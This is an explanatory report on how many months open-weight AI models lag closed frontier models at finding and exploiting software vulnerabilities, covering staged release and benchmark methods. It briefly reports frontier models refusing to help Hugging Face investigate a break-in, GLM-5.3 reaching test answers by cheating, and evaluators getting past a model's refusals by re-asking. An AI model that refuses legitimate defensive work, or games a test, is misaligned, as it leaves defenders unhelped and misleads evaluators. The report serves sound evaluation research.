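# How far open-weight and rival AI models trail the frontier in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities

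## Background: software flaws, AI models and staged release

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone can use to break its security, for instance to read private data, crash a machine or take control of it. Few people used to have the expertise to find such flaws and turn them into working attacks. AI models can now do much of both jobs. The most capable have so far been closed models, which a few American companies develop and run only as a service under their control. Rival developers, several of them Chinese, have reached similar levels later, often with models that anyone can download.

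The capability lag is the time between one model first reaching a given ability and a later open-weight or rival model matching it. It matters mostly because the people who maintain browsers, operating systems and hospital networks might use that time to find and repair flaws, if they have a strong model some months before attackers have one as good. How much they get done depends on getting repairs to users, which is usually slower than finding the flaws.

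### From a flaw to an installed update

All large programs contain bugs, and most bugs are minor. A bug is a vulnerability if it lets someone bypass the program's security. An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to do something the attacker wants. A patch is a change to the code that removes the vulnerability.

In an invented example, a free software library called Tern opens picture files, and a messaging app, a hospital records system and a brand of office printer all include a copy of it. Nine years ago, a volunteer wrote a line of code in Tern that uses the size listed in a file without checking that it is correct. Ordinary pictures list the correct size, so the line has never caused trouble, but a file that lists the wrong size can make Tern overwrite memory it should not touch.

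On 1 March a researcher reading the code, perhaps with an AI model, notices the line and writes to Tern's two maintainers. The flaw is a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability that has no fix yet. Many people use the term more narrowly, for a flaw the software's developers don't know about. The maintainers have thirty other reports waiting. They have to triage the reports, which means working out which describe real flaws, which are duplicates and which are serious. This takes hours even when there turns out to be no flaw.

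Suppose the researcher also sends a picture file that makes Tern crash. That file is a weak exploit, but it proves the flaw is real. A much stronger exploit would let the sender run any program on the victim's machine, which is called arbitrary code execution. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats discovery and exploit development separately because an attacker needs both, and a model can be good at the first and poor at the second. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Firefox's developer Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. But the exploits the model then wrote worked only in a test environment from which Anthropic had removed some of a modern browser's protections, including the sandbox that limits what a compromised page can reach.

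Tern's maintainers correct the line on 2 April and publish the new code. From that day the flaw is an N-day, a vulnerability that has been disclosed or fixed but is still present on systems that have not been updated. Publishing the fix helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the weakness. The messaging app sends the update to its users on 16 April. Its patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible in public source code and users receiving it, is therefore fourteen days. The hospital wants to test the update first and installs it in June, and the printers never receive it.

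Discovery took very little of that time. Martyna Chmura, writing for the research group BISI, argues in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) that AI is shifting the constraint in security from finding flaws to fixing them. Somebody still has to check each finding, decide how urgent it is, write a fix and distribute it. If models speed up only discovery, known but unfixed flaws will accumulate, mostly in old systems and volunteer projects like Tern.

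### Closed and open-weight models

A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers by training on a large amount of general text, which produces a base model, and then by post-training, which includes practice on particular tasks. Post-training alone can change a model substantially. For example, Z.ai, a Beijing company, built both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same base model. To do long jobs, a model also needs a harness, which is ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and a procedure so that it can read a codebase, run a program, check the result and try again.

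The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls. Every request passes through those servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, filter out dangerous answers, ban accounts, fix safeguards that users have bypassed, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Company announcements and news reports often call such models "open-source", though developers do not always publish the training data or code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the cyber abilities of models since 2023, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer permanently loses those options once the weights are public. A copy on a private machine sends nothing back to the developer, who therefore cannot monitor how it is used or cut off the user's access.

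The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. But that training is part of the weights, and AISI notes that someone who holds the weights can often undo it easily. The training may also have gaps from the start. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten exploit-building tasks that were not framed as malicious. Before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model afterwards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026).

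Released weights are also hard to recall, because deleting a model's download page does not delete the copies people already have. The page for Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026) on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, showed about 410,000 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions. Download counts include repeat downloads, so the number of people who hold a copy is probably a lot smaller.

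Anyone can download GLM-5.2, but with 753 billion parameters filling 1.51 terabytes, it is far too large to run on a home computer. CAISI ran it on data-centre processors in the cloud. People without such hardware can rent the model from a hosting company. In *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison counted nine companies offering it through one marketplace the day after the weights appeared. A hosting company could in principle monitor its customers, but customers who object can switch hosts or rent machines and run the model themselves.

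Openness also has benefits, some of them for security. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone else. It can adapt the model to its work, and no supplier can alter or retire that model. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety research requires, including some of AISI's. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. Most of the hosts that Willison found charged $1.40 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) for input and $4.40 for output, compared with $5 and $25 for Anthropic's comparable models. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

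Safeguards on closed models can also hinder defenders. In 2026, Hugging Face suffered a break-in that involved OpenAI's models. The American frontier models refused to help it investigate, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. The refusals presumably came from safeguards meant to stop attackers, which could not reliably tell an investigator from an intruder.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

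On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In *Project Glasswing* (2026) the company wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering.

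Anthropic described three of them. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the third case, the model combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. The maintainers had already patched all three. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that can later prove what the company knew without revealing the flaw.

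Outside testing supports much of the company's account of its own product, though some sceptics thought the account was exaggerated. AISI counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a clear advance in developing exploits. It was less certain about an advance in finding vulnerabilities, which earlier models already did well.

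Anthropic released the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. This is an example of staged release, in which a developer gives a model to some users, such as defenders, before others. Anthropic named eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised participants usage credits worth as much as $100 million, and said it would give $4 million to groups that help secure open-source software. The partners were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in widely used open-source code, and to share what they learned where they could. They later reported more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

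Anthropic started the project because it expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to developers with no commitment to deploying them safely, and it wanted defenders to have used the model by then. On this view, withholding the model only gives defenders more time. Anthropic acknowledged that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months. Chmura emphasises this mismatch and expects well-resourced organisations to have a temporary advantage, with comparable models likely to appear at other developers within three to twelve months. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI also thought more models with such abilities were likely, and it advised organisations to attend to basics such as regularly installing security updates.

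None of this establishes exactly how long that time is, and Anthropic gave no figure in its announcement. By 29 September, the company's researchers believed the time had passed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived, and pointed to Z.ai's new model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in how people see open-weight releases, so the claim needs checking against other measurements.

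The length of the lag does not by itself determine how much defenders gain from it. Defenders have a head start while they can use a capability and attackers have no equivalent. That head start begins only when a defender gets access, and the maintainers of a small project outside Glasswing may have had no access in April. It can also end before an open-weight model catches up, because an attacker might get what they need from a rival closed model with weaker safeguards.

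Anthropic has since widened access by opening a three-tier programme on 6 October, through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks on cyber work. Other developers have staged their releases over much shorter periods. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a planned two weeks while selected security partners used the model. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to chosen organisations first, with paying subscribers due to follow within days, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

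### Models and release dates

The frontier, meaning the highest capability measured in any model at a given date, moved several times between late 2025 and late 2026. An open-weight model can be announced before its weights are released, and until the release the developer can still control who uses it. Measuring the lag to the announcement therefore makes it look shorter than measuring it to the day the weights can be downloaded.

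Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 three days after releasing the model to its subscribers. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July (Beijing government, *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, 2026) and published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). Z.ai's two-week delay put the release of GLM-5.3's weights at about 28 August. They were out by 17 September, when CAISI published an assessment that ranked the model among open-weight models. The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

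Some evaluators of Mythos Preview tested an early internal version, which Epoch AI found to be very close to GPT-5.5. Others tested the stronger version that Glasswing participants received in April. The table refers to the April version.

| Model | Developer | Type | Announced or first released | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | November 2025 | No |
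| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Closed | February 2026 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed, selected users only | 7 April 2026 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | April 2026 | No |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 13 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 14 August 2026 | Planned for about 28 August 2026; out by 17 September |
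| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed, selected organisations first | 3 September 2026 | No |

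## How a capability lag is measured in months

To measure a capability lag, an evaluator tests an open-weight model, finds the earliest closed model that scored as well on the same tests, and subtracts the closed model's release date from the open one's. For example, AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, so it was four months behind. AISI also found that the same model got only as far on a longer simulated attack as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. The measured lag therefore depends on which tasks the evaluator uses and what it accepts as an equal score.

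### The gap in score and the gap in time

Suppose four invented models take the same test in the same year.

| Model | Type | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Closed | January | 30% |
| Birch | Closed | May | 45% |
| Cedar | Closed | September | 70% |
| Wren | Open-weight | November | 45% |

In November the best closed model, Cedar, scores 25 points higher than Wren, which is the gap in score on that date. The gap in time is six months, because Birch had already reached Wren's score of 45% in May. If a new closed model scores 90% in December, the gap in score grows to 45 points, but the gap in time at 45% is still six months.

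The table doesn't show how long open-weight models will take to reach Cedar's 70%, which Ihle (2026), in *How far behind are open models?*, calls the forward-looking question. By November they have trailed Cedar by two months, and the lag will grow until one of them reaches that score. The forward-looking question is the one that matters to a defender who has just been given Cedar, but evaluators can only answer the backward-looking question of how old the closed models matched by today's best open model are. Ihle also dates each gap by the open model's release. Dating it by the closed model's release would make recent gaps look too short, because the only recent closed-model records with a finished gap are those that open models matched quickly.

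Two models rarely get the same score, so an evaluator needs a rule for what counts as a match. In May 2026 Epoch AI applied one to its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score for general ability. For each day since January, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted a match if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of them. The average lag was four months. It rose to six months on the same data when Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's.

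As worded, this rule also counts the lag from a later date than simple subtraction does. Birch was the best closed model until Cedar came out in September, so the rule would put Wren about two months behind rather than six. Both figures are meaningful, but a defender who got Birch in May would have had it for six months before Wren came out.

Over the same period, the score gap averaged 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released more than eight months apart. An 8-point gap can therefore be converted to four months or eight, depending on the method.

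### Average success on a fixed set of tasks

The simplest scale is the share of tasks that a model completes. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on 70 tasks, allowing five attempts at each. It sorted the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need, from 18 tasks for technical people with little security background to 8 for experts with ten years or more in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level. This is better evidence of similar ability than an equal average would be, since one model could make up for failing the hard tasks by doing well on the easy ones.

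Averages are easy to understand, but they depend on the mix of tasks. If AISI had included more expert tasks, every model would have scored lower, and the differences between the strongest models would probably have been larger. Going from 50% to 55% may also take much less improvement than going from 94% to 99%, even though both are five-point gains. Finally, averages are only comparable between models that took the same test.

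### Time horizons

A time horizon replaces the score with a length of task. METR, a research non-profit, set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Testers record how long skilled people take on each task, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes people, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If a task takes people h minutes, the part in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

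A horizon should be reported with its success rate, because the same curve gives a different horizon for each rate. σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is ln 4, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon h divided by 4^(1/β), or a quarter of h when β = 1. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) quotes a METR result close to this ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%.

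Measured horizons also depend on the test conditions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on tasks like those in AISI's own suite, with at most 2.5 million tokens per task. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) put the best models of mid-2025 at only six minutes, even at 50% success. The two figures come from different tasks, so they do not show how much models improved between the two tests.

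Human completion times are often estimates. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, while the 2025 study used only estimates. If every estimate is twice as long as it should be, the lag doesn't change, because the horizons of open and closed models both double and the open model still matches the same closed one. Errors that affect only the long tasks are worse, since they stretch one end of the scale. Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find difficult.

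### Item response theory

CAISI instead works out how hard each task is from the models' own results. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, where the results have to show both how able the students are and how hard the questions are. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is:

p = σ(θ − δ)

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, so solving it counts for more.

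The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so the same rise in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales its charts so that 400 points means a tenfold change in the odds, as in chess ratings. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task about 91% of the time. Another 400 points raises the success rate to 99%.

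Models don't all have to take the same tests, provided the tests overlap enough. For example, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of its capture-the-flag tasks and used the fitted statistical model to estimate the overall score. Older benchmarks can also stay in the calculation, which helps when comparing models released years apart.

A weakness of this method is that it gives each model a single ability score, which assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models. A model trained heavily on exploits but not on networks would violate this assumption. CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber tasks, and the choice of scale changes GLM-5.2's measured lag by about two months. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the cyber scale but only GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on the overall scale.

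How reliable the ratings are also depends on the tests behind them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a wider margin of error than the other models because its rating is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Epoch AI's cyber index, which Barry uses for the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, draws on about fifteen benchmarks.

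### Converting months into a difference in ability

Time horizons make it easy to convert between the two gaps. Suppose the frontier's time horizon doubles every D months. In L months it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). An open-weight model with a lag of L months has the horizon that the frontier had L months ago, so:

frontier horizon ÷ open-weight horizon = 2^(L/D)

In February 2026 AISI estimated the doubling time, D, at 4.7 months for cyber tasks. With a lag of six months, the best closed model could handle tasks 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, times as long as the best open-weight model could. If the closed model could handle tasks that take an expert ten hours, the open-weight model could handle tasks that take about four.

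AISI's previous estimate of D, from November 2025, was eight months. At that rate, a lag of six months gives a ratio of only 1.7. So if progress at the frontier speeds up and the lag stays at six months, open-weight models fall further behind in what they can do.

The lag in months equals the doubling time, D, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two models' horizons. If testers estimate an open-weight model's horizon at half its true value, they add one doubling time to the lag, which is almost five months when D is 4.7. Comparing horizons measured at different success rates causes a larger error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was four times its 80% horizon, a difference of two doublings, or 14 months at the rate METR had measured at the time.

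The formula assumes steady growth, but Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's earlier trend. Just after a jump like that, the frontier is further ahead than the formula predicts.

### What makes the lag look longer or shorter

The choice of dates can introduce errors. Measuring to GLM-5.3's announcement rather than to the release of its weights shortens the lag by about two weeks, but the date used for the closed model can matter more. Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so a lag counted from public releases understates the distance to the best model that exists. The lag also depends on which version of a model is counted. Of the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, only the newer one completed both of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing multi-step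 attacks).

Tight token limits tend to make the lag look too short. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare results over time, but it found that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. The limit therefore holds back frontier models more than the models behind them. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when testers re-ran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that equals about eight months of progress, although some of the gain may come from the second try. However, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models as before when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks.

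A harness tuned to one model raises that model's score, so the lag looks too long if the tuned model is closed and too short if it is open. CAISI avoids most of this by running all models in the same simple harness, but small choices still affect scores. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. AISI used no special methods to get the most out of open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result, which would make its lags slightly too long. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) ran open models with the software and hardware that people used when each one came out. This recreates what users had at the time but leaves out any improvements that people later found for the same weights.

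Refusals can make the measured lag look longer or shorter, because tests usually score them as failures. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the newest closed models with the outer safeguards switched off. Otherwise, those models would have refused more often and the lag would have looked shorter. Refusals by an open-weight model make the lag look longer than it is for an attacker, who can often remove them. CAISI did not test any models with their trained-in refusals removed. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's requests, mostly on reverse engineering tasks, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

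If a model saw the test tasks in training, its score is too high. When this happens more to open-weight models, the lag looks too short. A model can also get the right answer in a way the test was not meant to allow. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular found the model had reached some correct answers by cheating. An evaluator who checks only the final answer would credit those answers.

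Tests also stop distinguishing between models that score near the maximum, so an open-weight model may seem to have caught up when it hasn't. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason some people saw little difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which newer tests clearly separate. The highest achievable score can be well below 100%. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60–70% of the benchmark's 898 real vulnerabilities allow arbitrary code execution at all, so Epoch AI treats 65% as full marks.

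AISI has a similar problem because only six tasks in its suite take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The model's time horizon could be far longer than the suite can measure. Cloutier and colleagues deal with tests that have become too easy by using a different set of benchmarks for each of three eras of model development. That seems reasonable, but it means no single scale covers 2023 to 2026.

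The frontier also advances only a handful of times a year, so one missing or delayed release can change a lag by months. Doubling times are a bit less sensitive to individual models. AISI found that its estimate of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 when any single model was left out. The first model to pass a given score is also often one that had a lucky run. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a score early by luck and makes the lag look longer.

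The choice of index can matter just as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score for general ability, and matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4. By that measure the model is 3.4 months behind, compared with about six months on CAISI's overall scale.

### Private and public benchmarks

Ihle's analysis is the most direct evidence on whether public tests make open-weight models look better than they are. It covers nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight that are wholly or partly private. In May 2026, open models trailed the frontier by 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on the public ones.

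Ihle set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Ihle counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, even if it appeared at several thresholds, and dropped a threshold if an untested model had probably passed it earlier. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, made most of the judgements about untested models, and people overruled some of them. This left about 110 gaps.

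Ihle suspects that developers of open-weight models filter test questions out of their training data less carefully, train towards the public tests, or both. A writer at the newsletter Interconnects AI presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones do, because they want to look close behind. The writer still considers their models strong and thinks it would be naive to attribute all their success to this focus. The newsletter's examples of tests where open models are very far behind, WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, are both among Ihle's private benchmarks, so they aren't separate evidence.

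CAISI's results fit the suspicion. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, they scored 42% and 78%. But PortBench is also harder for GLM-5.2, which leaves more room for a stronger model to pull ahead, so exposure to the public questions may not explain all of the wider gap.

The private figure may be too high. To keep their questions secret, private testers often send them to outside hosting companies rather than to the Chinese developers, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Some closed developers may also have had an advantage. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and some ARC-AGI questions pass through the companies' servers during testing. If that raised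 closed models' scores, they passed the thresholds too early. Private and public benchmarks also differ in subject matter. All three benchmarks that Ihle classes as reasoning tests are private, so the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from the effect of the subject.

Exposure to the questions probably explains a good part of the difference, though nobody has shown how much. None of the 17 benchmarks covers cybersecurity, so applying the result to hacking is an extrapolation. But ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, the two main cyber tests in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, are public. If the same pattern holds for them, lags estimated from such tests are too short, possibly by several months.

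## Measured lags on cyber benchmarks, 2023 to 2026

For open-weight models released since the start of 2025, testers have mostly measured cyber lags of four to ten months. Tests from 2023 and 2024 did not report lags in months, though one suggests a lag of more than a year. The recent estimates share many of their tasks, so they are less independent than they look. Three of them use Cybench, a set of puzzles from 2024.

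### Early puzzles and disclosed vulnerabilities

Early tests of hacking ability mostly used capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), security puzzles in which the model must break into a small program or website and retrieve a hidden string. These tasks are easy to grade automatically because a computer only has to compare the string with the right answer. InterCode-CTF, from 2023, took its puzzles from a contest for school pupils, and NYU CTF Bench, from 2024, took them from a contest for university students. Cybench was harder, with 40 tasks that Epoch AI describes as professional-level puzzles from four competitions.

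Lags are difficult to calculate from these sets because testers ran them in different ways. OpenAI, for example, mainly uses the hardest part of a subset of NYU CTF Bench and gives credit if any of 12 attempts succeeds. It also changed its set-up between its o3 and GPT-5 models, so Epoch AI keeps the two groups of results separate.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, published in April 2024 by Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois, tested models on 15 real vulnerabilities that were already public. The researchers gave each model the published description and a set of tools. GPT-4 exploited 87% of the vulnerabilities, while GPT-3.5 and every open-weight model they tried exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only 7%, so it could use a known flaw far more easily than it could find one.

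GPT-4 first came out in March 2023, so open-weight models were probably already more than a year behind on this task. The result is rough because a score of zero doesn't show whether a model nearly succeeded or never got started, and because the open-weight models of early 2024 were small by later standards.

That gap didn't last. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta released in July 2024, was 71 days behind the closed frontier in general ability. By 2025 open-weight models could also exploit some known flaws. DeepSeek R1, released that January, succeeded on 27% of CVE-Bench, a set of web applications with known vulnerabilities. Nobody seems to have tested newer open-weight models on Fang's 15 flaws, so we don't know when one first matched GPT-4 on them.

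The early puzzles are now too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview to have practically reached the maximum score on Cybench. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that in 2025 the harder CTFs were very difficult for people without much security experience, even with eight hours and help from that August's best models as chatbots. People with no security expertise can now solve all of those CTFs by handing them to an AI agent, which can run programs and check the results itself.

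### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cyber. Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on 6 November, and concluded that it was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics.

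CAISI gave these success rates on its two cyber benchmarks:

| Model | Type | Released | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | January 2025 | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | May 2025 | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open-weight | May 2025 | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| gpt-oss | Open-weight | August 2025 | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 65.6% | 73.5% |
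| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open-weight | August 2025 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open-weight | November 2025 | 50.5% | 40.0% |

CAISI did not convert these scores into months, and two closed models are too few to do it properly. But Kimi K2 Thinking lagged by more than five and a half months, since it scored lower on both benchmarks than Claude Opus 4, which had come out that much earlier.

The results are less clear for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It scored slightly higher than Opus 4 on Cybench, less than three months after Opus 4 came out, but 24 points lower on CVE-Bench. The Cybench difference is about one task out of 40, so it could easily be luck, but the CVE-Bench difference is much too large for that. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same week as gpt-oss, and GPT-5 scored far higher on both benchmarks, so gpt-oss clearly wasn't OpenAI's best model for hacking.

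CAISI may have found wide cyber gaps partly because its cyber tests leave more room for scores to differ. GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 by 34 points on Cybench but by less than one point on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test on which both scored about 90%.

The only estimate in months for this period comes from AISI, which disclosed in July 2026 that its internal tests had found open-weight models released between January and September 2025 to be 6 to 10 months behind the closed frontier. AISI didn't name the open-weight models or the closed models they matched, so outsiders can't check the range. Kimi K2 Thinking, released slightly later, lagged by at least five and a half months, which is consistent with AISI's range. A lag of more than half a year in 2025 is therefore fairly well supported.

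### Lyptus Research's time horizons

In 2026 Lyptus Research, a group that studies AI and cybersecurity, measured the lag with time horizons instead of success rates. Its study used 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The tasks came from sources that included all three early CTF sets, CVE-Bench, and CyberGym, where a model must use a described flaw to crash a real program. The study also included some much shorter command-line exercises.

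Ten offensive security professionals calibrated Lyptus's estimates of how long each task takes a person. This makes them more trustworthy than the estimates in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, an earlier study that used the same general method on five benchmarks and was presented as a rough research note, written mainly to learn from. The two studies still found similar doubling times for cyber horizons, about five months in the earlier study and 5.7 months since 2024 in Lyptus's.

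In Lyptus's tests, the 50% horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 3.2 hours for the best models of early 2026. GLM-5, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 11 February 2026, was 5.7 months behind, according to 4o4-ai's summary of the AI newsletter *Import AI 452*.

The lag happens to equal the doubling time, so GLM-5's horizon was probably about half the frontier's, or 1.6 hours.

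Counting back 5.7 months from GLM-5's release gives late August 2025, two weeks after GPT-5 came out. Lyptus therefore probably read the lag off its trend line rather than matching GLM-5 to a particular closed model. This smooths out the effect of irregular release dates, but makes the lag depend on how well the trend line fits. The Decoder applies the figure to open models in general, although it is an estimate for one model.

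### Two institutes' tests of GLM-5.2

Among open-weight models, the evidence is best for GLM-5.2, because CAISI and AISI both tested it within weeks of its release and matched it to the same closed model.

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026. The main cyber tests were ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an exploit for a given flaw, and CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult puzzles from a platform at Arizona State University. CAISI's statistical model also included older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the combined cyber scale. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, so the lag was 4.3 months.

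To avoid handicapping the model, CAISI used the compressed version that Z.ai appears to serve to customers, with the settings Z.ai recommends. It also checked for configuration errors by reproducing Z.ai's own scores on two non-cyber benchmarks.

GLM-5.2 was still well behind the best closed models of the time. On CTF-Archive it solved 39% of the puzzles, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 4.8, 66% for Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a puzzle were 3.7 times GLM-5.2's, a gap of about 230 points on CAISI's scale. Mythos Preview was behind GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive but clearly ahead of it on ExploitBench, so the measured lag could differ considerably depending on which test is used.

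AISI published its results in the same month. Its 70 tasks cover vulnerability research, web exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and cryptography. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each may have been the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, both released on the same day in February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of five months.

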